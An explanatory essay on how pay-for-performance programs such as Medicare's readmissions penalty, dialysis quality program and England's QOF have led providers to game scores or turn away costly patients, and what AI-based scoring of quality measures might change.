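# Gaming and Patient Selection When AI Scores Decide What Hospitals Are Paid

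## How do scores become money for hospitals, and where can AI do the scoring?

Under pay-for-performance, part of a health care provider's income depends on its scores on quality measures. A quality measure is a number that stands for some aspect of care, such as the share of heart failure patients who return to hospital within a month. The program owner, usually a government agency or an insurer, runs the scheme and pays according to the scores. The measured entity is the hospital, clinic or health plan that receives a score. Most measures now in use are fixed indicators, for which the program owner publishes one rule and applies it to everyone. In an AI-scored measure, a trained model produces at least part of the result, for instance by reading doctors' notes.

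Paying providers according to a score rewards anything that improves the score. A provider can improve it by giving better care, but also by changing what it records or whom it treats. Whether AI scoring would encourage or hinder the last two depends partly on which part of the calculation uses the model.

### The main programs

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it and spends nearly $1 trillion a year on Medicare patients (Norton 2024, *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs*). For most hospital stays, CMS pays a single sum, which it sets in advance based on the diagnosis, the severity of the illness and the treatment. Its quality programs then raise or lower that sum.

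Since October 2012, CMS has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often, under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. It penalized 2,334 hospitals for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). That was about 80 percent of hospitals, up from 78 percent a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*).

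Under hospital value-based purchasing, CMS withholds 2 percent of each participating hospital's base payments and redistributes the whole amount according to scores, as it explains in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Any hospital's gain therefore comes from money withheld from other hospitals. The dialysis quality program cuts payments by up to 2 percent for facilities that miss a minimum total score. In a March 2026 report on its measurement priorities, CMS calls the dialysis program the first Medicare pay-for-performance initiative.

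More than half of all Medicare beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. CMS rates these plans on a scale of up to five stars and pays bonuses based on the ratings. It also pays insurers more for members with more recorded illness, so recording more diagnoses can raise an insurer's income.

England's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) pays general practices, not hospitals. *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a guide from the British doctors' union, the BMA, describes it as a voluntary annual reward program. Practices earn points, which are converted into money. According to Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF 'refinements' and additional points worth £25m*, 18 extra points for 2026/27 are worth roughly £25 million across the country.

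### From the record to the payment

Heart failure readmissions are a good measure to trace because every step is public. A doctor writes notes during the stay, and a hospital coder translates them into diagnosis codes on the bill, which Medicare calls a claim. CMS calculates the measure from claims and enrollment data, without reviewing the patient's chart.

The denominator, the set of cases that count, comes from those codes. The National Quality Forum, a US body that vets quality measures, gives the definition used for 2016–2019 data in its *Measure Worksheet*. CMS counted stays by patients aged 65 or over who had a principal discharge diagnosis of heart failure and a full year of earlier claims. It excluded, among others, patients who left against medical advice and those who had received a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump.

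Success means no unplanned admission in the 30 days after discharge. An unplanned return for any cause, even a broken hip, is a failure. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a return to a different hospital also counts against the first one. CMS ignores some planned admissions, such as scheduled procedures.

Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so CMS uses risk adjustment to correct scores for how ill the patients were. In the 2016–2019 version, a statistical model estimated each patient's chance of readmission from 37 risk factors drawn from claims. CMS uses these estimates to calculate two rates for each hospital. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have had with the same patients, and the predicted rate also accounts for the hospital's own record. The excess readmission ratio is the predicted rate divided by the expected rate. A ratio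 above 1 means the hospital did worse than its mix of patients would suggest. Recording more diagnoses raises the expected rate, which lowers the ratio even if care doesn't change.

To turn the ratio into a payment cut, CMS sorts hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare patients who are poor enough to also qualify for Medicaid, and finds each group's median ratio for each condition. A hospital is penalized for a condition if it had at least 25 discharges for it and its ratio is above its group's median. CMS combines the penalties for six conditions and procedures into one percentage, capped at 3 percent, and cuts the hospital's base payment for every traditional Medicare stay by that percentage, whatever the patient came in for. A hospital with $100 million in such payments can lose up to $3 million a year.

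Because the benchmark is a median, about half the hospitals in a group will exceed it on any one condition however good care becomes nationally, and with six conditions most hospitals are likely to exceed it on at least one. The 80 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that care is bad. Hospitals' scores are also close together. In the National Quality Forum's data, covering about 1.3 million admissions, the adjusted readmission rate was 20.3 percent for a hospital at the tenth percentile and 23.7 percent for one at the ninetieth. When the measure's developers randomly split hospitals' patients into two halves and scored each half separately, agreement between the two scores was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Because the scores are so close, a modest change in coding or in the mix of patients can move a hospital across the median. Hospitals have to make any such change early, because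 they get 30 days to dispute CMS's calculations but cannot correct the underlying claims at that stage.

Other Medicare programs turn scores into money differently. In the program on hospital-acquired conditions, CMS ranks hospitals and cuts payments to the worst quarter by 1 percent. In value-based purchasing, it scores each hospital on each measure against other hospitals and against its own past, then uses the higher score, according to CMS's *The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*. Norton traces how a single death changes a hospital's mortality rate, then its points, its total score, its bonus percentage and, about two years later, its payments. He and his colleagues found that one more death did not change future payment for about a third of hospitals, because parts of the formula are flat. Among the rest, the median reward for avoiding a death was under $10,000. The incentive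 to avoid deaths, like the incentive to manipulate scores, is therefore strong for some hospitals and absent for others.

The QOF formula is simpler. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives it as

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available.

One childhood vaccination indicator carries 18 points, with thresholds of 86 and 96 percent. A practice that vaccinates 89 percent of eligible children is three-tenths of the way between the thresholds, so it earns three-tenths of the points, or 5.4. A practice that raised its rate from 50 to 60 percent used to earn nothing. From April 2026, a second formula rewards improvement on the childhood vaccination indicators, and a practice that makes the same improvement earns 5 points.

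### Raising a score without better care

Gaming means raising a score without improving the care behind it. Suppose a heart failure patient returns 20 days after discharge and the hospital keeps her in a bed under "observation", an outpatient billing status. Only inpatient admissions count as readmissions, so her return is left out of the measure. Observation is the right choice for some patients, but it is gaming when the hospital chooses it because of the score rather than the patient's condition. Real improvement would have kept her well enough to stay at home. Fixing a billing error, where staff had entered an observation stay as an admission, is not gaming.

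Cream-skimming, also called patient selection, means taking or keeping patients who help a score or a profit margin and avoiding those who harm it. *Paying for Performance in Population Health* (Asch and Werner, 2010) uses the example of a common diabetes measure, the share of a clinic's diabetic patients whose long-term blood sugar is below a set level. A doctor can raise that share by dropping patients who struggle to control their blood sugar, which improves the clinic's score without improving any patient's health. Removing a patient who has moved away or never had diabetes only corrects the list.

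Documentation inflation is a rise in recorded illness or recorded care that outruns any change in patients or treatment. Asch and Werner point out that doctors can inflate the same diabetes measure by diagnosing the disease too freely, which adds mild cases that are easy to control. This response is the hardest to tell from honest correction. If a heart failure patient has kidney disease and the coder missed it, adding the code makes the risk adjustment fairer. But if the code rests on one doubtful blood test, adding it is upcoding, which means reporting diagnoses or services beyond what the patient's condition or care supports. Both appear in the claims as a longer list of diagnoses, so someone has to read the chart to tell them apart. NHS England changed its rules for counting patients with chronic lung disease in 2026/27 to address both possible under-recording and over-recording. Its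 local commissioners may also ask a practice why its disease rates differ from the expected level, and may inspect a sample of records.

These categories overlap, since a clinic that drops a patient to raise its score is also gaming the measure. It is still useful to separate them because they harm different people. Cream-skimming hurts the patients providers turn away, while documentation inflation mostly costs the program owner and the hospitals that code more modestly.

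### Why a partial measure pulls effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* gives a general explanation of why paying for scores distorts work. A worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher reward for the measured task draws time away from the others. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the best contract may attach only a weak reward to the measured one, or none. In a hospital, for example, a nurse who spends an hour telephoning recently discharged heart failure patients cannot spend it on patients whose conditions fall outside the program.

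George Baker added a different point in 1992, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. He argued that a reward should be weaker when the actions that raise the measure match less closely the actions that create value. Workers often know which actions raise the measure without creating value, and they will choose those actions if they are easier. An hour spent searching charts for diagnoses that a coder missed may lower a hospital's readmission ratio as surely as the nurse's calls do.

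Neither argument shows that unmeasured care must suffer. If a hospital meets its heart failure target by building a better discharge system, patients with other conditions may benefit too. Asch and Werner cite two studies in which unmeasured care did not decline while providers worked on measured care, though they consider the question unsettled. Baker's problem depends on how hard it is to change the record compared with changing the care, and AI could affect both.

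### Three jobs for a model

Some measures are calculated from claims, so no one has to read clinical notes. Others require chart abstraction, in which staff or contractors paid by the hospital read a patient's record to decide whether the provider met the measure. An AI model can take over that reading.

*Extraction.* The program owner keeps its published rule, and the model only finds the facts needed to apply it. The National Quality Forum's *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025), a draft guide for program owners, discusses a measure of delayed blood clot diagnosis that uses software to search clinical notes for early symptoms. That software follows hand-written language rules, but a large language model could do the same job.

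An AI model can replace the statistical formula behind risk adjustment and predict how each patient should have fared. It may find patterns that a list of 37 factors misses. But the National Quality Forum warns that outsiders may not be able to see which variables such a model uses or how it weights them, whereas review panels can currently inspect both.

*Judgment.* The model reads the record and rates the care itself, with no rule linking the record to the rating. In principle this best addresses the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, because a model that reads whole records can take in much that no indicator covers. Baker's problem remains, because the hospital being measured writes the record. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, found the strongest evidence for AI in structured tasks that people can audit, and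 its evidence favored leaving judgments of quality to humans.

Extraction is the scoring job that has been tested in a randomized trial. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) used SEP-1, a 63-step Medicare measure of treatment for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. CMS recently added SEP-1 to value-based purchasing. The researchers randomized 66 emergency physicians at two San Diego hospitals. A small language model checked every sepsis patient's notes against the SEP-1 rule at discharge. One group of physicians promptly received an email about each case, with reasons for any failure. The other group heard only about cases in the routine sample sent to CMS, three to four months later. Expert reviewers made the final decision on each case and agreed with the model 92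 percent of the time.

Compliance was 82.9 percent in the group with prompt feedback and 70.1 percent in the other. Most of the gain came from one item, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which a physician can satisfy either by giving the fluid or by recording a valid reason to give less. The groups did not differ significantly in the amount of fluid patients received or in deaths, although the trial was too small to settle either point. Boussina and colleagues accept that better documentation, rather than different treatment, may explain part of the result. Their trial tested the model as a way to give doctors feedback, and no payment depended on its verdicts. Trials of prediction or judgment as a basis for hospital scores may exist, but I know of none.

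## Did paying for scores improve care?

In the San Diego trial, scores rose, but the care patients received did not clearly change. Researchers who evaluated the larger programs, which tied substantial payments to scores, often found similar results. Effects on patients were small or undetectable.

These effects are hard to isolate because CMS applied its main programs to nearly every hospital at about the same time. Readmissions and deaths were already changing for other reasons, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate a program's effect from those changes. Researchers need to compare against hospitals that faced a weaker incentive or none, and these are scarce. Milstein and Schreyoegg reviewed 34 hospital schemes in OECD countries and found no statistical evaluation for about half of them, according to *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling*.

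### The readmissions penalty

Fewer patients returned to hospital after Congress created the readmission penalty in 2010. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, first reported that the share of patients with an unplanned readmission for any condition fell from 16.7 percent in 2010 to 15.0 percent in 2016. It later raised the 2016 figure to 15.6 percent because it had left out readmissions after the end of the fiscal year. The decline was therefore about one patient in a hundred. For the conditions in the program, most of the decline came before 2014.

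Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives under the rules to estimate how much of the decline the penalty caused. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty and finds that those responses also reduced deaths from heart attacks. Better care explains about half of the decrease in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting fewer of the patients who came back. A returning patient who is sent home from the emergency department or kept for observation isn't counted as a readmission, whether or not that was the right decision for her.

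The working-paper version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* links this change to the money because hospitals became much less likely to admit returning patients who could trigger a penalty, but no less likely to admit those who could not. It estimates that readmissions fell by 5 percent and deaths within 30 days by 3 percent. It also contains suggestive evidence that the stricter admissions harmed the patients they affected, so a program can help the average patient while hurting a smaller group.

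Other economists found that the penalty had little effect. In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) argue that most earlier studies used designs that cannot separate the penalty's effect from other trends. Their own test uses the threshold at which the penalty starts and then grows. If hospitals respond to the money, their later readmissions should show a bend at that threshold.

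They also explain why hospitals might not respond:

- MedPAC put the preventable share of readmissions at only 11 percent, and hospitals are poor at predicting which patients those will be.
- About two-thirds of 30-day readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when the patient's own circumstances and other providers matter more than the hospital does.
- In the first five years, CMS penalized 53 percent of hospitals every year and 11 percent never. Ziedan and Kaestner estimate that only about a fifth of hospitals were in much doubt about whether they would pay.

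This is a serious challenge, but this kind of test is most informative about hospitals near the point where penalties begin. It is less informative about hospitals far above that point, and it would not detect a response shared by all hospitals, such as a general push to improve discharge planning after 2010.

The evidence in the penalty's favor comes mainly from comparing hospitals with more and less at stake. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* followed hospitals from 2016 to 2019. Excess readmissions fell most where the initial incentive was largest and rose by 4 to 7 percent at hospitals with no incentive. An earlier analysis also found the greatest reductions at the worst-performing hospitals, according to Harvard Medical School's *See Change*. Some of this is regression to the mean, because a hospital that had an unlucky year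 will usually look better the next year even if it changes nothing, and a lucky one will look worse. In the 2016–2019 data, this effect accounted for about a third of the improvement associated with larger incentives, and the pattern remained after correcting for it.

Hospitals' coding and missing patient data also weaken the case for the penalty. MedPAC attributes part of the fall in risk-adjusted rates to coding. CMS calculates the penalties without Medicare Advantage patients, which shifts nearly $300 million a year in penalties between hospitals, more than half the total, according to Michigan Medicine's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, study finds*. CMS has issued a rule to include those patients, but it will not affect penalties for several years, so a good deal of the money will reward and punish the wrong hospitals until then.

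### The dispute over heart failure deaths

If hospitals avoided readmitting patients who needed a bed, some of those patients may have died. Researchers have argued about this most for heart failure. According to the trade publication OR Manager, a study of 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals found that 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0 to 18.4 percent after the program began, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent and one-year deaths from 31.3 to 36.3 percent. These are before-and-after figures, so they reflect anything else that changed for heart failure patients in those years as well as the penalty.

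Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) asked the same question about heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. According to AJMC's *HRRP May Have Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure*, they found more deaths in the 30 days after discharge among heart failure and pneumonia patients once the program was in place. The opposing study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, covered 2006 to 2014 and also found that deaths after discharge rose for both conditions. But the rise started before the program existed and did not speed up when Congress announced the program or when penalties began. Deaths in hospital fell for all three conditions.

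The two sides agree that deaths rose but disagree about whether the penalty made them rise faster. MedPAC concluded that the program did not increase deaths and offers a plausible reason for the rise. Between 2010 and 2017, heart failure admissions fell from 18.0 to 16.4 per 1,000 Medicare patients, probably because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside hospital. The patients still admitted were then sicker on average, and more of them left for hospice care. By 2017 the heart failure death rate, not adjusted for how sick patients were, had returned to its 2011 level.

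On balance, the evidence suggests that the penalty did not cause a large rise in deaths. It does not rule out the narrower harm that Gupta's working paper suggests, because a few patients wrongly sent home from the emergency department would barely change the national death rate.

### Value-based purchasing

Hospital value-based purchasing looks weaker than the readmissions penalty. Congress introduced the program nationwide even though its forerunner, a Medicare trial called the Premier demonstration, had no significant effect on 30-day deaths from heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery, according to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*.

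Figueroa and colleagues then compared 2,919 hospitals in the national program with hospitals outside it, using data on 2.4 million patients from 2008 to 2013. Healthcare Dive reported that deaths from three conditions fell by 0.13 percent a quarter in the program's hospitals and 0.14 percent in the others. The difference was not significant, according to *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment*.

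The comparison group is a problem because most hospitals outside the program were critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017) argued in *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* that this kind of comparison is invalid because critical access hospitals are too different. They were criticizing a later evaluation that used it and found little benefit. Their objection is fair, but discounting evidence against the program does not show that the program improved care.

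Norton and his colleagues avoided the problem by comparing participating hospitals with one another. Using their estimates of what each hospital stood to gain, they tested whether larger rewards went with larger improvements, and found that they did for seven of 15 measures. The largest difference in improvement was between hospitals with no reward for improving and those with a small one, so modest sums may be enough to get a hospital's attention. This is the best evidence that value-based purchasing changes behavior, although the other eight measures showed no clear response.

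Other findings point to a weak program. Congressional auditors at GAO found that most hospitals gained or lost less than half a percent of their payments, and that most quality trends did not shift noticeably after the program began. Hospital officials told the auditors that the program reinforced work already under way but did not lead to major changes.

### The three hospital programs together

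The readmissions penalty, value-based purchasing and the hospital-acquired conditions program began within a few years of one another, so a study of any one of them may pick up the effects of the others. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (2022) therefore examined all three together, using hospital records from 14 states for 2007 to 2016. For each measure, it compared the trend in the year before Medicare announced that it would pay for that area of care with the trend in the year after payment began.

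Deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia had been falling before the announcements and rose slightly after payment began. Of 13 death rates, only one improved significantly, and that improvement disappeared under a different statistical model. Of the 12 patient safety measures in the programs' areas of focus, four improved, including breathing failure after surgery. Five worsened, including the composite safety score that CMS uses for payment, and three did not change significantly.

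Trends also worsened for stroke deaths, which the programs did not target, and for patients whom Medicare did not insure, so the worsening does not prove that the programs killed people. It probably had a broader cause, possibly a growing share of sicker patients in hospitals. But if the programs had delivered a large benefit, the trend should have been better for targeted conditions or for Medicare patients, and neither trend stood out.

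### Nursing homes

Medicare also pays skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients after a hospital stay, partly based on their readmission rates. Burke and colleagues published the most extensive evaluation of this program in June 2025. They analyzed 17.4 million stays from 2011 to 2021 and, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compared facilities that relied heavily on Medicare with those with the fewest Medicare days. Readmissions did not fall, deaths did not rise, and the facilities did not appear to delay sending patients back to hospital.

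The incentive may have been too small. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that the median facility lost $10,336 over three years, while the hospital readmissions program cost hospitals more than $160,000 a year on average, according to Penn LDI. This explanation seems to conflict with Norton's finding that small rewards can work. But nursing homes often lack the staff and money to improve, and their bonuses and penalties varied from year to year, so a facility could not count on being paid for its effort.

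### Physicians who choose their own measures

Medicare's main pay-for-performance program for physicians scores about 880,000 clinicians. Practices choose most of the measures, and in the quality category they can report any six of nearly 300. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (Roberts, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows how practices used such a choice in two earlier programs.

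From 2014, practices with 100 or more clinicians had to publish their patients' survey ratings of care, including communication and timely access. The practices could choose whether those ratings also counted toward their payment score. Roberts and colleagues ranked 301 practices by their first ratings. In the first year, 78.9 percent of the top fifth and 65.9 percent of the bottom fifth chose to count them, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years later, after the practices had seen their results, 96.3 percent of the top fifth and 67.9 percent of the bottom fifth did so.

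A practice that does this can earn a bonus for already being good, without improving anything. This is gaming, though it breaks no rule. Two-thirds of the lowest-rated practices still included their ratings. Roberts and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the payoff limited the gaming, because each measure was only one part of a composite score.

Removing the choice would stop this kind of gaming, but it might not improve care. Roberts and colleagues also compared practices of 111 to 150 clinicians, which had to publish their ratings, with practices of 50 to 89, which did not. They used surveys of 21,738 patients from before the requirement and two to three years after it. Patients' experiences did not improve more in the larger practices. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss. The requirement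 covered only publication, so the effect of a mandatory payment program remains uncertain.

### England's general practices

The QOF is the most studied payment scheme in primary care. In *General practice incentives*, Harris, Rhee and colleagues (2026) synthesized 20 reviews of payment schemes, many of which covered the QOF. They found sufficient evidence that pay-for-performance, combined with other forms of payment, brings small improvements in quality. The gains were clearest for processes, such as recording a patient's risk factors, and for intermediate results, such as blood sugar. The more rigorous reviews were less likely to find benefits.

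Improvement tended to level off once practices reached the top threshold for payment. Some reviews found that care outside the scheme did not improve or got worse.

It is much less certain whether the QOF saved lives. Harris and colleagues found insufficient evidence that incentives in general practice reduce deaths, largely because few researchers have measured health outcomes directly. Even with better data, the QOF's effect would be difficult to isolate, because it began across the whole UK in 2004 and left no comparison group of practices within the country.

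*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores in poorer areas fell behind those in richer areas in the scheme's first year, then caught up over the next two. The gap did not close in Scotland, which had the QOF but not the national strategy against health inequalities that England ran at the time, so the strategy is a likelier cause of the improvement than the payments. Holdroyd and colleagues also note that practices can game the rules for excluding patients from targets.

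### The baseline for AI scoring

Recent assessments of pay-for-performance are mostly lukewarm. *Value-Based Payment in Medicare* (2025) describes mixed success, overall results that fall short, and side effects that widened existing disparities. Paragon Health Institute's *Beyond Box-Checking* calls on Medicare to end its pay-for-performance programs. MedPAC would keep the principle but replace the hospital programs with a single one that uses a few broad measures and targets that hospitals know in advance. The new program would cover patients with all conditions, which makes each score less subject to chance.

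Andrew Ryan and Farzad Mostashari debated this question at a public event hosted by Penn LDI in November 2025. Mostashari, whose company helps physician practices work under such contracts, defended a different model, in which groups of doctors share in the savings when their patients cost Medicare less. He said spending grew 6.8 percent in 2024 for patients in that program, compared with 10 percent for others. Ryan, a health policy researcher, replied that sicker patients tend to leave the program, which makes its savings look larger. He said of financial incentives for quality in general, "Maybe it gets providers to document more."

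AI scoring therefore has to improve on programs that helped patients only slightly. On Gupta's more favorable estimate, the readmissions penalty cut readmissions by 5 percent, or one per 100 discharges if about 20 of those patients would otherwise have returned. Better care accounts for only about half of that reduction. For deaths, the safest assumption is no average change, except possibly among heart attack patients. In general practice, the baseline is a small improvement in recorded care that stops at the payment threshold.

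An AI-scored measure would have to preserve or exceed those gains, and a higher score alone could not show that it had. The gain in sepsis compliance in San Diego was far larger than the gains from most of these programs, but it would not be an improvement in care unless patients also received different treatment or fared better.

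## Do providers turn away patients who would lower their scores?

Small average gains can hide losses for the patients who lower a score. A provider who finds such patients hard to help can refuse them, ease them out or, where the rules allow, exclude them from the calculation. Researchers have looked for this behavior in dialysis, heart surgery and general practice. The evidence is strongest in dialysis, because Medicare repeatedly changed which patients lowered a score, and the kinds of patients who left changed as well.

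### Dialysis patients who cost their facility points

Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients go to a facility three times a week, for three to four hours a visit. Since 2011 Medicare has paid facilities a single sum that covers the treatment and its injected drugs. Because a fixed sum rewards a facility for doing less, Congress also called for the dialysis quality program, which has penalties of up to 2 percent.

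Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues (2023), in *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, studied 1,018,413 dialysis patients at 7,770 facilities. Only about 0.8 percent of patients switch facilities in a given month, since they make the trip so often and want to stay close to home. The researchers counted a switch only if the patient stayed in the same hospital region and did not return to the old facility within six months, which leaves out people who had dialysis on vacation.

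They then gave each patient a penalty score. They checked the patient against every standard Medicare was using at the time and weighted each failure by how much that standard counted toward the facility's total. Scores ranged from 0, for a patient who met every standard, to 1, for a patient who met none.

Simply comparing high and low scorers would prove little, because patients who ignore medical advice may have worse test results and also change facilities more often for their own reasons. Bertuzzi and colleagues avoided this problem by using Medicare's revisions to the program. Medicare changed the standards or their weights almost every year, often just before or even during the year being scored, so the same blood test result could lower a facility's score one year and not the next. For example, low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, counted against facilities when the program began, but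 Medicare then dropped it.

Among patients who had started dialysis in similar health, those who met none of the standards were 71.5 percent more likely to switch facilities in a given month than those who met them all. When the researchers also held patients' current test results constant, so that only the rule changes could affect the result, the figure fell to 14.3 percent. The lower figure is better evidence that the program caused the moves, but it may be too low, because the sample includes many facilities that were in no danger of a penalty and because the figure doesn't count patients who were pressured to leave but stayed. Both figures compare patients who met every standard with those who met none, and few patients meet none. A more typical difference in penalty score raised the chance of switching by 2 to 10 percent.

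The most convincing evidence comes from two numbers doctors use to track how well dialysis clears waste from the blood. The urea reduction ratio (URR) is the percentage of urea, a waste product, that a session removes. Kt/V measures much the same thing but gives different results for patients of different body weight, so a patient can pass on one and fail on the other. Medicare scored facilities on URR until 2013 and then replaced it with Kt/V. Before the change, patients with a poor URR and a good Kt/V were more likely to leave their facility than patients with the opposite results. Afterward, they were less likely to leave. Doctors used both numbers throughout, so it is hard to see what else would have caused this reversal just when Medicare changed which number it paid for.

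A facility can benefit from losing only a few patients. The average facility has 50 patients who count toward its score, and Bertuzzi and colleagues calculate that one in the bottom tenth could go from the worst possible score to the best by dropping three. Suppose 47 of a facility's 50 patients meet the standard, a rate of 94 percent. If the other three leave, the rate rises to 100 percent without any improvement in the remaining patients' dialysis. Facilities probably don't plan this precisely, because they can't predict mid-year how one patient will affect the final score. The researchers think facilities follow rules of thumb about which patients to avoid.

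Medicare does not release the reasons for moves, so the evidence that patients left unwillingly is indirect. Among patients who moved, those with the highest penalty scores traveled about a mile farther to their new facilities than the others did (the average was 11 miles). Their new facilities also had death rates about 6 percent higher in relative terms, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for current health. These patients did not seem to be moving for better care in either analysis. Arlene Mullin, who founded a patient advocacy group, describes "a flood of calls" toward the end of each year from patients whose facilities have dropped them.

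Facilities also improved some patients' care, mostly where it was profitable or cost them nothing. While Medicare still paid separately for injected drugs, facilities gave patients with low hemoglobin more iron and more EPOGEN, an anemia drug, and earned money on the extra doses. When Medicare began to penalize high blood calcium, they prescribed more cinacalcet, which lowers calcium and which facilities did not have to pay for. Its use among patients with high calcium rose by about a quarter in a year.

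A poor Kt/V also has a simple remedy, a longer session. But a longer session ties up a machine the facility could use for another paid treatment, and treatment times did not rise after Medicare added Kt/V to the program. The pattern of departures reversed on this measure. Facilities seem to have taken the easier way to a better score, as one would expect from Baker's 1992 argument.

Few of the country's dialysis patients lost their place because of the program. Bertuzzi and colleagues' cautious estimate is that it caused 163 extra moves a year, or 1,306 from 2010 to 2017. Their larger estimate would imply roughly 900 a year. But the penalty never exceeded 2 percent of payments, so this is weak evidence of what facilities would do with more money at stake.

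### Surgeons with published death rates

New York State published death rates after coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. This put surgeons' reputations at stake. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that deaths after the operation had fallen, and the program looked like a great success to some observers.

Asch and Werner summarize other research on who was having the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in 2003 that bypass patients were less severely ill after public reporting began, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding sicker ones. A 1996 study found that the New Yorkers who had the surgery in neighboring states were sicker than before, as one would expect if doctors were sending difficult cases to places where nobody published the results. Werner and Asch found that the gap in bypass surgery between white and minority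 patients widened, and suspected that surgeons were treating race as a sign of higher risk.

A surgeon who operates only on healthier patients will have fewer deaths without getting better at surgery. Choosing healthier patients explains the fall in deaths as well as improved skill does, and both may have contributed. Death rates among surgical patients cannot distinguish between the two because they leave out the people surgeons turned away. Refusing to operate is not always harmful, since some very sick patients would have gained nothing from surgery. A surgeon who became more careful about operating on them was giving better care.

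Asch and Werner call the evidence of manipulation mixed, which seems fair. The New York findings are consistent with one another, but each has an innocent explanation, and none is as convincing as the reversal in dialysis. Still, they suggest that providers may select patients even when no payment depends on the score.

### Patients whom British practices leave out

Exception reporting under the QOF allows general practices in the United Kingdom to exclude a patient from the calculation for a measure without losing money. The accepted grounds include extreme frailty, a drug allergy, a recent diagnosis, a patient's refusal of treatment, and a failure to respond to three invitations in a year. Martin Roland, who advised on the negotiations that produced the rule, writes in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* that it would be wrong to expect a doctor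 to work hard on the cholesterol of a diabetic patient who is dying of lung cancer.

The excluded patient stays on the practice's list and can still receive treatment, so this is milder than what happened in dialysis. The effect on the score is the same, however:

achievement = patients who meet the target ÷ (patients with the disease − patients excluded)

In the scheme's early years, one indicator gave practices up to 19 points for controlling blood pressure in patients with heart disease. Practices started earning points when they controlled it in 25 percent of these patients and earned the maximum at 70 percent. A practice that controlled blood pressure in 60 of its 100 heart patients would earn about 15 points. If it excluded 15 of the other 40, its rate would rise to 60 out of 85, or 71 percent, and it would earn all 19 points.

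Most practices excluded few patients. In Doran's analysis of the first year in England, the median rate was 6 percent, and 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) examined the reasons 8,229 English practices gave for excluding patients in 2008–09. About 41 percent of exclusions were logistical, for instance because the patient had only just joined the practice. Another 30 percent were refusals by the patient, and 19 percent were clinical. Together the exclusions added almost £31 million to the cost of the scheme, or 58 pence per patient.

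Several authors concluded from such figures that gaming was uncommon. *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) reports the same conclusion from another of Doran's studies, and Roland also thinks gaming has not happened on a large scale.

But a low average exclusion rate doesn't rule out gaming, because a practice just short of a target needs only a few exclusions to reach it. In Doran's first-year data, the exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2008) compared pay with care at 8,407 English practices. Across 65 indicators, practices earned a share of the maximum payment that was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the share of patients who received the care. Exclusions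 accounted for just under half of the gap, and the rest arose because practices could earn full payment without reaching every patient. Some of those exclusions were surely appropriate, so the gap isn't a measure of gaming.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, used the payment formula as a better test. Excluding another patient raises a practice's pay only if the practice is below the upper threshold. The value of a point also rose by 75 percent between the first and second years, which strengthened the incentive for practices that had fallen short. Among 916 Scottish practices, those below the threshold in the first year excluded 8.55 percent of patients in the second, compared with an estimated 7.25 percent without the incentive. The paper also gives a smaller estimate of the excess, 0.87 percent of patients, or about 11 percent of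 all exclusions.

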